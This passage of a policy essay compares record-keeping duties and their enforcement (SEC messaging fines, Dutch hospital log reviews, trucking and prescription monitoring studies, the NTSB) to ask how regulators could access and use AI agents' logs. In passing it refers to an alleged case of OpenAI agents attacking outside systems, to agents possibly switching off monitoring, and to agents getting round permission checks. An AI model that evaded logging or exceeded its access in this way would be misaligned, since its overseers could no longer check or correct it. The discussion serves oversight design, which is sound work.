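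This solution is harder for a regulator to use than for a private plaintiff. The regulator has to keep the material secure, and Bonta alleges that government computers were among the targets of OpenAI's agents. Letting the regulator's experts read the logs at the company avoids creating another copy, but leaves the company in control of the room, the software and perhaps the search tools.

Legal privilege is harder to overcome. Attorney-client privilege protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects much of the work that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. In the Workday case, a magistrate judge applied privilege to the company's bias tests, so the plaintiffs couldn't see them, even though the tests might have been central to the dispute.

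Privilege protects a company's communications with its lawyers, but not the facts in them. If an agent contacted an outside server at 3 a.m., the company can't make that fact confidential by describing it in an email to a lawyer. A log that software wrote before any lawyer was involved should therefore be hard to withhold as privileged. A report explaining the same log may be easier to withhold if lawyers commissioned it to help them advise the company.

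The regulator's claim is strongest for the raw logs, which may run to millions of entries, and weakest for the analysis that would help it read them. A company that expects a lawsuit also has a reason to send every internal investigation through its lawyers. The usual remedy is to have the company list the documents it is withholding, with the date, author and reason for each. A judge can read disputed documents in private and decide whether the company may withhold them. Even if the company wins, the regulator learns from the list that the documents exist.

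### Five ways to reach the same log

An oversight body can get records through a request, a subpoena, a court order, a standing right of inspection or automatic transmission. These methods differ mainly in who can delay access and what consequences they face for doing so.

| Means of access | Who can delay it | For how long | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The company | Indefinitely, if no law requires an answer | Fifteen states' letter to OpenAI |
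| Subpoena | The company, and then the court that hears the objections | Past the deadline until a judge rules, which can take many months | California's privacy agency was in court about a year and a half after it began investigating |
| Court order | The company, through motions and appeals, and the court itself | Until the judge refuses more time and no appeal suspends the order | Order for OpenAI's training dataset |
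| Standing right of inspection | The inspectors, if they are short of staff, and a judge where the law requires permission | Until inspectors arrive and find the right files | The AI Office's power to enter premises and copy records |
| Automatic transmission | The company, by breaking the rule or through a technical fault | Until the next scheduled transmission, if the system works | A rule that sent each day's agent logs to a regulator overnight |

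The European Commission can fine a company that ignores its requests. Where there is no such penalty, a regulator has to rely on the company wanting to look cooperative. OpenAI was probably keen to do so in August, when its spokesman promised to send a technical report to the authorities and then publish it. But that report would give investigators little advantage, because everyone would soon be able to read it.

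Under a subpoena, the company searches its own files and decides which ones fit the request, and the regulator sees the result. In an inspection, the regulator can search the records itself, opening a database and asking an engineer what a field means. An inspector who sees that alerts stop for three hours can ask why at once, whereas a lawyer exchanging letters might need months to discover that the alerts existed. But an inspector can't see what the company has already deleted, so the AI Office needs its power to order a company to retain data as well as its power to enter the building.

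With automatic transmission, the log leaves the company before anyone knows whether it will matter, so the company cannot select the harmless entries after an incident. Nobody has to draft a request either. In the invented example of 1,000 breaches, this would remove the step where most cases were lost, because the oversight body requested only 4% of the surviving records.

It would also give the body a great deal to read. The complaint attributes 17,600 actions to the Hugging Face attack over two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. Those are only the hostile actions, and a regulator would receive them mixed with the ordinary work of every other agent at the company. It would need software to find them and staff to check the software's results, or the records would sit unused in a government archive.

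Duties to report incidents are much cheaper and also get information to the regulator without a request, but the company decides what to report. OpenAI allegedly admitted 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed 27. That gap suggests how much can depend on the company's decision, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as different definitions of an incident or a plan to publish more later. The lawsuit could also affect future reports, because Bonta uses the number of incidents OpenAI admitted as evidence against it, and another company's lawyers may conclude that it is safer to count fewer.

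A regulator could also receive a list of the logs without the logs themselves. Every hour, the company would have to send a short entry for each group of agents it was running, giving an identifier, the model version, the number of actions logged, the planned deletion date and a hash of the log so far. The list would contain no prompts, customer data or attack methods, so the trade secret objection would be much weaker. After an incident, the regulator could demand particular logs by their identifiers and use the hashes to check whether anyone had changed them since.

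Such a list would help even if agents had switched off the monitoring, provided that a separate system reported which agents were running. A group of agents that was still running but had stopped logging would appear with a count of zero, and the regulator could ask about it that day. If the same system ran the agents and produced the list, a fault or falsification could leave those agents off the list. The company could still refuse to hand over the full logs, so the regulator would need a subpoena or a right of inspection to read them.

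## When is failing to keep records itself punished?

A regulator that overcomes every objection may still find that the company never kept the log. This usually benefits the company, because the regulator has to prove a breach without that evidence. Some laws remove the benefit by making failure to keep the record a separate offence. The regulator then has to show that the company was required to keep the record and didn't, but not what the record would have contained.

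Since December 2021, American financial regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $3.5 billion for failing to archive employees' business discussions on WhatsApp and other private channels.

### Two offences in one text message

The main duty comes from Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Brokers must keep all communications relating to their "business as such" for at least three years and promptly give the SEC copies when it asks.

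Suppose a trader texts a client about a company that is about to be bought, and the trader's firm keeps no copy. To prove insider trading, the SEC has to show what the text said, that the information was confidential and that somebody traded on it. It can prove the record-keeping offence just by showing that the trader sent a text about the firm's business and the firm didn't keep it. This would be an offence even if the text were harmless, such as one about the price of a bond.

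Even the offence that is easier to prove requires some evidence of what the text was about, since the rule doesn't cover personal messages. If the trader and the client both wiped their phones, the SEC might be unable to prove either offence.

A recent case against the brokerage Arete Wealth Management shows how much simpler a record-keeping charge is than a fraud charge. The SEC alleges that Arete's brokers used text messages to hide that they were selling clients shares in an oil and gas venture, which turned out to be a fraud. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the theory that hiding the sales this way was itself securities fraud, but let the record-keeping charge go forward (Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*). Arete had argued that the phrase "business as such" was too vague to enforce. The judge found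 that the texts dealt with soliciting customers, investments and fundraising, and readily concluded that this was a broker's business. The SEC still has to prove its allegations.

### How the regulators discovered the missing messages

The campaign began with an unrelated investigation by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, into some of JPMorgan's trading. The CFTC had subpoenaed the bank for communications. Someone outside the bank then gave the regulator texts and WhatsApp messages from JPMorgan's traders, including some that the subpoenas covered but the bank hadn't produced. When CFTC staff raised this, according to the CFTC (2021), JPMorgan told them it knew that employees had been using unapproved channels widely and for a long time.

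The people the traders chatted with had their own records of the conversations, which JPMorgan couldn't delete. Without those records, the bank's response to the subpoenas would have looked complete.

JPMorgan prohibited business messages on private channels, but some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing the policy sent them too. This fits what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal rules and its actual practice. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the bank also admitted that it had often failed to search employees' personal devices when answering subpoenas.

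The SEC opened investigations into other firms and encouraged them to report themselves. In the next large group of cases, 16 firms collected messages from the phones of a sample of their bankers and traders. The SEC (2022) found the same failing at all 16, among senior executives as well as junior staff.

### What the firms paid and had to change

The average penalty fell steeply as the campaign went on:

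| Date | Regulator | Firms | Total penalties | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | SEC | JPMorgan | $125 million | $125 million |
| September 2022 | SEC | 16 | $1.1 billion | $69 million |
| August 2024 | SEC | 26 | $393 million | $15 million |
| September 2024 | SEC | 11 | $88 million | $8 million |
| January 2025 | SEC | 12 | $63 million | $5 million |
| September 2025 | CFTC | 3 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |

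The table leaves out several smaller groups of cases and most of the CFTC's penalties, including $75 million from JPMorgan. By December 2024 the CFTC (2024) had imposed $1.23 billion on 28 institutions. The SEC's total reached $2.3 billion in 95 actions.

Many of the firms in the later groups were smaller, which explains part of the fall. Some also reported themselves, including three of the 26 firms in the August 2024 group. Those three paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel, while the other 23 paid nearly $17 million on average. But size and self-reporting don't explain the last row, which includes BNY, a large bank that had paid the SEC $40 million over similar allegations thirteen months earlier.

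Nearly all the firms had to admit the facts, which is rare in SEC settlements, and most had to hire an outside compliance consultant for several years. Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) describes both conditions as unusual burdens. JPMorgan's consultant had to review how the bank stored messages from personal devices and how it dealt with employees who broke the rules. These conditions punished the firms and also corrected their archiving and supervision, but not their trading.

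### The critics take over

The SEC's five commissioners approved the early settlements unanimously, according to the law firm Proskauer. In mid-2024 two of them, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, began to object to the penalties and the conditions attached. That September they dissented from a case against Qatalyst Partners, which had been trying to control such messages for at least sixteen years, and wrote that firms didn't seem to have "an achievable path to compliance". In ThinkAdvisor's *Texting Crackdown a 'Cash Cow' for the SEC* (2024), Peirce calls poor record-keeping "a serious problem" but says the typical case had uncovered no fraud or other wrongdoing, and that the SEC should have worked out better rules with the industry first.

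CFTC commissioner Caroline Pham made a narrower legal objection. The CFTC's record-keeping rules list particular kinds of record, such as orders and messages about prices that lead to a trade. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Off-Channel Communications Matter*, Pham (2024) argued that the evidence against the broker Cowen, which paid $3 million, didn't show that its registered staff had broken those rules.

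After the change of administration in January 2025, critics of the campaign led both agencies. Pham became acting chair of the CFTC, and Paul Atkins, who has said a regulator shouldn't have acted as the SEC did, became the SEC's chairman. Nicodemus (2026) reported that by March 2026 the SEC had brought no similar group of cases for more than a year, and that Uyeda had told a conference of investment advisers that the agency would no longer prioritize cases about private messages alone. In its annual results the following month, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC described the 95 actions as a misuse of resources that had "identified no direct investor harm".

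The CFTC closed its remaining cases cheaply. According to Banking Dive, the $500,000 penalties of September 2025 came from what Pham called an "enforcement sprint", meant to clear technical violations so that staff could concentrate on fraud.

The SEC hasn't undone the earlier settlements, however. Sixteen firms asked it to soften theirs, arguing that firms caught later had got better terms. It refused in April 2025, over Peirce's dissent (Private Equity Law Report's *SEC Denies Motion to Amend and Stay Settled Orders Over Off‑Channel Communications*). It also passed up a convenient chance to drop the record-keeping charge against Arete. In January 2026, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, fined another firm $750,000 over private messages.

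The SEC may change Rule 17a-4. The rule has included the phrase "business as such" since 1961 without defining it, according to *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* by the law firm Sidley. The SEC's 2026 agenda included two proposals to loosen record-keeping rules. The SEC scheduled both for October, and one would clarify or remove the phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026).

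### A hospital that kept its logs but didn't check them

In 2018 the Haga hospital in The Hague reported to the Dutch data protection authority that staff had looked at a celebrity's medical file. An internal investigation found that 197 employees had opened the file, 100 of them without a proper reason. The hospital later revised the 100 to 85.

Haga could count them because its software logged everything that staff did in a patient's file. But Dutch health care standards also require hospitals to review such logs regularly, and Haga rarely did. Between January and October 2018, it checked the log of the celebrity's file on its own initiative and the logs of six other files because patients or employees asked. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the hospital €460,000 for reviewing its logs too little and for letting staff log in with only a password (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke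 boete*, 2019). A court reduced the fine to €350,000 in 2021, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker.

The authority also ordered the hospital to fix both faults by October 2019 or pay €100,000 every two weeks, up to €300,000. The fine was for weak security, so the authority didn't have to establish which of the 197 employees had broken the rules.

Haga planned to check six randomly chosen files a year and said that checking more would take too much work. It roughly estimated that the first steps of a check took eight hours, a third to a half of the total, which puts a full check at 16 to 24 hours. At that rate, checking one file for every hundred of its 28,500 annual admissions would occupy three or four people full-time. The authority replied that six files were far too few for a hospital of that size, and that Haga hadn't shown that software couldn't help.

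It did accept another part of Haga's plan, a weekly review of every time staff used an emergency button to open files they weren't normally allowed to see. A company that can't read all its AI logs could likewise review all the riskiest entries each week, such as those where an agent tried to get round a permission check.

The Dutch authority later fined a second hospital, OLVG in Amsterdam, after two reports of staff and working students looking at patients' files. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Boetebesluit OLVG* (2021) describes an investigation that again covered both logins and the checking of logs. American financial regulators also punish firms for leaving records unread. In its 2024 fiscal year, the CFTC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $200 million because billions of orders had never reached the firm's systems for detecting suspicious trading. That is more than twice what the CFTC fined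 JPMorgan for the missing messages.

### An archive that outsiders couldn't use

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish archives of the advertisements they show. Researchers can search these archives for scams or covert political campaigns without asking the platforms for their internal records.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. One concerned X's advertising archive, which the Commission found insufficiently transparent and too unreliable for researchers to examine properly (Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission didn't need to identify a single harmful advertisement to establish this breach. The other two concerned X's paid "blue checkmark", which the Commission considered deceptive, and researchers'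 access to public data. The Commission gave X 90 working days to deal with the faults in the archive and in researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

Unless the law requires archives to be searchable, a platform could comply with one that nobody can search. An AI company could similarly hand over millions of log entries without explaining the fields, and a duty only to "keep logs" might not prohibit this.

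### When a jury may assume the worst

If a party to a lawsuit has destroyed evidence, a judge may let the jury infer that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. Lawyers call this an adverse inference, and unlike a fine for a missing record, it can help to prove the original accusation.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits when American federal courts can act against a party for losing electronic evidence. The party must have had a duty to preserve the evidence because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, and must have lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it. The evidence must also be impossible to restore or replace. If the loss has harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party, or decide the whole lawsuit against that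 party, only on finding that it intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

Suppose a company's hiring software rejects an older applicant. If the company deletes its logs every six months, and the relevant ones are gone before anyone mentions a lawsuit, the jury won't be told to infer anything from the deletion. If an engineer deletes the logs a week after the applicant sues, to keep them from her lawyers, the jury may presume that they showed discrimination. If the engineer forgot to switch off automatic deletion, the judge can try to repair the harm, for instance by letting both sides present evidence about the missing logs, but can't tell the jury to presume that they showed discrimination.

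Intent is hard to prove, and the rule helps only someone who is suing or likely to sue. Rule 17a-4, by contrast, applies from the moment a broker sends a message, whether or not anyone foresees a dispute, and a firm can break it through carelessness. The two rules can also reinforce each other, because a company that has to keep its logs for three years will struggle to argue that deleting them after one was routine.

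### Does this only punish paperwork?

SIFMA, which represents American securities firms, complains that the SEC's campaign imposed strict liability and focused on records instead of the misconduct they might reveal (AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules*). The complaint has considerable merit, because SEC staff rarely connected the missing messages to a fraud and the agency's orders didn't require anyone to trade differently. Choe and Patrone add that a rule written for letters and memos now covers the modern equivalent of hallway conversations, which firms never had to record.

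But JPMorgan admitted that its failures had delayed the SEC's access to evidence in several investigations, and that in some cases the evidence was permanently lost. For the 16 firms of 2022, the SEC said only that this had "likely" happened. Lost evidence harms an investigation, but it harms investors only if the investigation would have found something. So when the SEC complained in 2026 that the cases revealed no direct harm to investors, it did not contradict what it said in 2021.

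It's also hard to know what the missing messages contained. The firms recovered some from the phones they sampled, and if many of these had revealed fraud, the SEC would presumably have brought more fraud cases, which counts in SIFMA's favour. But employees with something to hide had the most reason to delete their messages, so a sample of surviving messages would tend to miss the worst ones. In the Arete case, the SEC alleges that the brokers texted to avoid their firm's review.

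The objection is stronger against the size of the fines than against the offence itself. But very small fines give firms little reason to keep incriminating records. Suppose a trader's messages would prove a fraud that carries a $20 million fine. A firm that cared only about money would rather lose the messages if the fine for losing them were $500,000, the amount BNY paid the CFTC in 2025, but would keep them if it were $75 million. Deliberately destroying evidence can be a crime, but a firm that never sets up an archive has no records to destroy. By Becker's reasoning, the fine for a missing record has to depend partly on what the record might have proved.

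### Which of these features do AI record duties have?

The messaging, hospital and advertising cases all rest on a duty that an outsider can check, and in none of them did the penalty depend on proven harm. They differ in how precise the duty is, who does the checking and what hold the regulator has over the business:

| | Brokers' messages | Dutch patient files | Advertising archive | High-risk systems under the EU AI Act |
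|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required record | Every communication about the business | Who opened which file, when and for whom | A usable public archive | For most systems, events relevant to three general purposes |
| Who checks without a complaint | SEC and FINRA examiners | The hospital, regularly | Researchers and the public | National authorities, on no set schedule |
| Penalty without proof of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
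| Hold over the business | Registration to trade | Fine and repeated payments | Fine and a deadline for repairs | Fine and possible loss of the EU market |

Routine inspection matters because missing records are otherwise rarely noticed. MirrorWeb's *Off-Channel Enforcement* reports that FINRA found more than 10,000 unarchived WeChat messages at the brokerage Velox Clearing during a routine examination. An examiner who visits every few years can find such gaps without a tip-off. MirrorWeb sells archiving software, so it has an interest in stressing the danger.

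The financial regulators can also threaten a firm's registration. When the CFTC fined JPMorgan, the regulator's acting chairman, Rostin Behnam, described complete and accurate records as "required in order to operate in our industry". The Dutch authority and the European Commission had no comparable licence to threaten, and relied on financial penalties and deadlines.

The EU AI Act sets penalties and controls access to the market, but for most systems its logging duty is so vague that it would be hard to find a provider guilty of omitting a particular field. The Act requires companies to monitor their systems but doesn't specify how often anyone must read the logs, which was the deciding issue in the Haga case.

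Its retention period is also short. The SEC charged JPMorgan in December 2021 over messages going back to January 2018. If brokers had only had to keep messages for six months, most of the missing ones could have been legally deleted by the time anyone looked.

A provider of a general-purpose model doesn't break the Act's logging duty by never creating a log. California's lawsuit against OpenAI has the same weakness. If some of the company's agents left no logs, the state probably can't seek a penalty for that alone.

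Some AI agents may already fall under a stricter rule. Choe and Patrone include AI agents' messages to customers among the records that financial firms now have to consider. If a broker's agent emails a client about an investment, the email seems to concern the broker's business as much as one from a human employee would. If so, Rule 17a-4 would make it an offence not to keep the email. The client would have a copy, so a regulator could discover that the broker's was missing in the same way as at JPMorgan. The rule would not clearly cover the agent's tool calls or rejected drafts, since those aren't communications with anyone. In 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that might have extended record-keeping duties to more of what such software does.

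## Does mandatory recording change how people behave?

Fines for missing text messages can make brokers keep better archives, but that doesn't show whether brokers treat clients better when they know their firm keeps their texts. Three American laws, on trucking, prescriptions and mining, offer better evidence. Truck drivers had to keep a more reliable record of their working hours, which inspectors already checked. Doctors in some states had to read a record that already existed. Mining companies had to show investors a record that was already public.

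Researchers studied all three laws by a method called difference in differences. They measured how much conduct changed among those the law affected, and subtracted the change over the same period among those it didn't affect:

effect = (after − before, affected group) − (after − before, unaffected group)

The subtraction removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups, such as a recession. It gives the wrong answer if the groups would have diverged even without the law.

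### Truck drivers kept to their hours and drove faster

The United States limits truck drivers' working hours to reduce crashes caused by fatigue. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all of them have had to use electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate. Inspectors check drivers' logs during millions of roadside inspections a year, and on 1 April 2018 the government raised the penalties for driving without a device. It had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

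*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking firms with eight large carriers before and after the mandate. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. The large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them.

The mandate clearly improved compliance with the hours rules. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MHL News article by the same three researchers, reports that inspectors found an intentional violation in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate, 8.0% in its first months and 6.0% under strict enforcement. The rate then levelled off at 5% to 6%. The researchers suggest that inspections are so rare that some drivers still expect to gain from breaking the rules. Becker's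 formula predicts this when the chance of being caught is low.

These percentages include missing and false logs as well as excessive hours. Automatic logging makes missing and false logs rarer even if drivers work the same hours, so part of the improvement may come from better record-keeping. But it also exposes long days that drivers could have hidden on paper, so excessive hours could have fallen more than the figures suggest.

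Unsafe driving violations, which include speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often, increased over the same months. Independent owner-operators committed an average of 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 a week in the same months of 2018, a rise of 43%. For large carriers the rise was 6.5%. The published study's estimate for single-truck carriers is lower, at 26%, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

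After electronic logging devices became mandatory in trucking, crashes involving small firms did not fall relative to those involving large firms, and may have risen. The raw number of crashes involving owner-operators rose by 11.6%. Balthrop said in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* that the increase in unsafe driving had likely caused an increase in accidents. The published abstract makes a weaker claim, that the results "call into question" whether the monitoring improved safety.

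The likely explanation is that most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. Suppose a driver used to spend 12 hours on a 660-mile trip, averaging 55 miles an hour, and falsified the logbook to hide the twelfth hour. If the device now holds the driver to 11 hours, the log is accurate and lawful, but the driver has to average 60 miles an hour to make the same trip. Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", a term from criminology for switching to a different offence when one becomes riskier.

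The hours rule was also an indirect way to prevent crashes. Earlier research had found that fatal truck crashes had a fairly limited link to fatigue and a much stronger one to unsafe driving, so even a small shift from tired driving to fast driving could cancel out the benefit.

A critic quoted in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputes the finding on speeding, though not the one on crashes. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement with the eight months after and found that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry. His comparison doesn't separate small firms from large ones, and his "before" period includes more than three months in which the mandate was already in force. Many carriers bought systems that send a truck's speed to the office along with its hours, and he thinks drivers slowed down because their employers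 could now see their speed.

The comparison between small and large firms could also mislead, because small firms might have responded differently to some other event in 2018. The National Academies, which advise the American government, note substantial evidence that larger carriers comply better with safety rules, but a permanent difference like this doesn't bias the method. The researchers reached the same conclusion after accounting for shipment volumes, the number of carriers and the number of inspections. Their data end five months after strict enforcement began, so drivers may have adjusted since. But FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that about five years into the mandate, the government still couldn't confirm that it had made roads safer.

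### Doctors changed little until they had to look

Someone who could act on a record may never open it. Police supervisors, for instance, may be allowed, but not required, to watch body camera footage. American states tested the difference between the two when they tried to reduce the misuse of opioids, a class of addictive painkillers.

Nearly every state set up a database of prescriptions for controlled drugs. A doctor who looked up a patient might find that five other doctors had recently prescribed the same painkiller, and refuse to write a sixth prescription. But few doctors used these databases. In the first year of Florida's voluntary system, fewer than one in ten physicians created a login. When New York made consultation compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

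*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) compared the two kinds of law. Between 2007 and 2013, seventeen states introduced databases that doctors did not have to consult, and ten required doctors to consult one in at least some circumstances. Nine of those ten already had a database, so the new law mainly changed whether doctors read it. The study used a random 5% sample of patients with the standard coverage and drug plan of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, which gave about 950,000 patients in each half-year.

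| Among patients taking opioids, the share who in half a year had | Doctors may consult the database | Doctors must consult it |
|---|---|---|
| Opioids from five or more prescribers | No clear change | 8% lower |
| Opioids from five or more pharmacies | Higher | 16% lower |
| Four or more visits to a new doctor | Higher | 14% lower |
| Overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | No clear change | 6% lower |
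| More than seven months' supply | No clear change | 5% lower (weaker evidence) |
| An opioid poisoning | No clear change | No clear change |

The two increases under voluntary databases are probably due to chance, since a voluntary database shouldn't lead patients to use more pharmacies. The compulsory laws had much larger effects among patients who had previously used five or more prescribers. The share of these patients using five or more pharmacies fell by about a quarter.

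The 8% reduction is modest in absolute terms. About 230 of every 10,000 patients taking opioids obtained them from five or more prescribers in half a year, and the reduction would leave about 212. The laws also led some residents to get more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, where the home state's database was no obstacle, though the evidence for this is weaker. The laws had no clear effect on poisonings, the most important harm. The researchers suggest that some patients found other sources, which insurance records don't show.

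The scope of the duty also mattered. Five states required doctors to check the database for all opioids and in all settings, whether or not they suspected misuse. Three required a check only if the doctor suspected misuse, and two covered only pain clinics or a single drug. The broadest laws tended to have the largest effects on the quantity of opioids patients obtained, although the differences weren't always statistically clear. A doctor who checks only when suspicious will miss the patients who seem most plausible, and those are the patients the database is most useful for finding.

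Several other explanations fit the results less well. Some states changed other opioid rules at the same time, for example by letting assistants search the database, but those changes had little effect in states without compulsory checks. A general change in prescribing would have affected antidepressants and cholesterol drugs, but the laws didn't alter prescriptions for either. Doctors may also have feared punishment, because licensing boards can use the data in disciplinary proceedings, as The Incidental Economist's *Do prescription drug monitoring programs work?* points out. But if that fear were the main cause, the voluntary databases should also have had some effect wherever boards could see them.

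Other researchers' results mostly agree. Earlier studies that grouped compulsory and voluntary checks together generally found little or no effect, and Buchmueller and Carey argue that including the voluntary databases lowered the average. They also cite a 2016 study by Dowell and colleagues in which compulsory checks were associated with fewer overdose deaths in the general population, a more encouraging result than their own on poisonings.

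### Mines became safer when investors saw the same facts again

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. Companies registered with the SEC had to list their mines' serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in their regular financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger and ordered miners out of an area, the company had to announce the order to investors within four business days.

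All of this was already public, because the federal mine safety agency had published records of inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and it often listed a mine under a subsidiary's name, so investors had to work out which parent company owned it.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners had to make these reports with mines whose owners didn't, from 2002 to 2013. After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the mines covered by the requirement, relative to the others. The covered mines averaged 1.45 injuries for every 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people, so a 13% fall means about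 one fewer injury a year for every 500 full-time workers.

Minor citations also fell, even though companies didn't have to report them. This is evidence against the possibility that inspectors were downgrading serious violations to minor ones because companies now had more to lose from a serious citation. The injury figures cover only deaths, permanent disabilities and absences of at least a week, which would be hard for a mine to hide. As safety improved, coal output per hour of work fell by about 7%. Christensen and colleagues put the extra labour cost at about 0.9% of revenue.

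The disaster itself might have frightened listed companies more than private ones. To check, the researchers looked at a 2006 mine safety law that followed a similar disaster but applied to every mine. They found that listed and private companies responded to that law alike.

Investors seem to have been part of the cause. When a company announced an imminent danger order, its share price fell by an average of 0.41% over two days. Before the law, when such orders appeared only on the agency's website, prices hardly moved. For a company worth $10 billion, that fall is $41 million, compared with $152 million in agency fines on the entire industry in 2011. But the statistical evidence for the price falls is weak, and three-quarters of the companies never had to make such an announcement. Senior managers also had to certify the quarterly financial reports, which now included the safety records.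 The study can't separate the effect of pressure from investors from that of the managers' own embarrassment.

This is good evidence for Fung, Graham and Weil's view that publicity can change conduct, but it doesn't show that publicity can replace sanctions. Inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and they could fine or close mines in both groups. The study therefore measures the effect of adding publicity to existing inspections and penalties. Most of the facts that companies had to publicise, including citations, also came from those inspections.

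### How far this applies to AI

The EU AI Act's logging duties don't begin until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on behaviour. The trucking, prescription and mining studies are the next best evidence, but AI logs differ from those records in several ways.

Some rules for AI systems are as definite as a limit on driving hours. For example, a company might forbid its agents to work for more than an hour without a human check, and a log would make that easy to verify. The trucking study suggests that breaches would fall if someone inspected the logs, but also that an inspector should ask how the agents now finish their work in time. If the company earns money per completed task, it might do every check on time but let the agents skip software tests or give them wider access to its systems, which would make them more dangerous.

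Unlike a record of driving hours, which doesn't show lane changes, an agent's log can show which tests the agent skipped, but someone has to think to look for them. A truck driver in a hurry has fairly few dangerous options, and a police officer can see most of them from the roadside. An agent with access to email, code and payments has far more, and no rule lists them all.

The prescription laws are easiest to copy where the record is short and the reader has a decision to make. A doctor reads one patient's history and then either writes the prescription or refuses. A law could similarly require a recruiter to open an applicant's log entry before confirming a rejection. But an AI agent's log can run to thousands of entries, more than any employee could read before approving the next step. Employees required to consult the whole log would probably mark it as reviewed without reading it. Requiring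 them to read only the riskiest entries, as the Haga hospital planned to do each week, would be closer to what the prescription laws required of doctors.

Companies may prefer to read their logs only when something looks wrong, much as the weaker prescription laws had doctors check records only when they were suspicious. The incentives also differ, because a doctor loses little by refusing one suspicious patient, while a company that finds a fault in a profitable product may have to withdraw it.

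The effect of publicity on mining companies would be harder to reproduce with AI companies. Mine inspectors write citations under common definitions, so investors can compare one company with another. AI companies mostly count their own incidents, so a company required to disclose in its financial reports how often it lost control of its agents could choose a definition that kept the number small. Companies without publicly traded shares would also face no pressure from a falling share price.

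The people in these studies could change their own conduct once they knew that someone would see the record. The threat of losing pay or a licence cannot deter hiring software, so a logging duty has to influence the people who build and run it. That could make the duty more effective in one respect, because an engineer can correct a fault for every employer that uses the software, whereas each truck driver decides separately whether to speed.

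The EU's rules will eventually allow a similar comparison, because the exemption for older hiring tools will leave some of them without a logging duty. Researchers could send employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and compare the results from exempt tools with those from newer ones. The comparison would be imperfect, because providers choose when to launch, and those with the most to hide have a reason to launch early. The Act's other high-risk duties begin on the same day as the logging duty, so the comparison would measure their combined effect. To measure the effect of reading the logs, researchers would need some national authorities to inspect them routinely and others to do so only after complaints.

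## What can an overseer achieve if it can read the records but not punish?

Many oversight bodies can read an organisation's records but can't fine it or order it to change. They include the American board that investigates air accidents, New York's civilian board for complaints against the police, and the outside evaluators who have worked inside AI companies since the summer of 2026. The judges who supervise a large American surveillance programme don't fine anyone for an improper search either, but they can refuse to approve the programme's rules. These bodies have had very different results, mostly because of what happens after they read the records.

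### Air accident investigators can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and other serious transport accidents in the United States. An airliner carries one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, and investigators read both after a crash. They can also subpoena documents. After determining the probable cause, the NTSB sends recommendations for changes to manufacturers, airlines and, above all, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation. The NTSB can't ground an aircraft, fine an airline or rewrite a rule.

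The recipient of an NTSB recommendation doesn't have to follow it, but must reply formally, saying what it will or won't do and why, according to the FAA's introduction to its database of this correspondence. The NTSB then grades the reply using the grades listed in its *Status Explanation*. It can give the same poor grade to a recipient that refuses, which it can ask to reconsider, and to one that agrees but acts too slowly.

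By 2019 the NTSB had issued more than 14,900 recommendations, and recipients had acted favourably on over 80% of them. The rate stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009).

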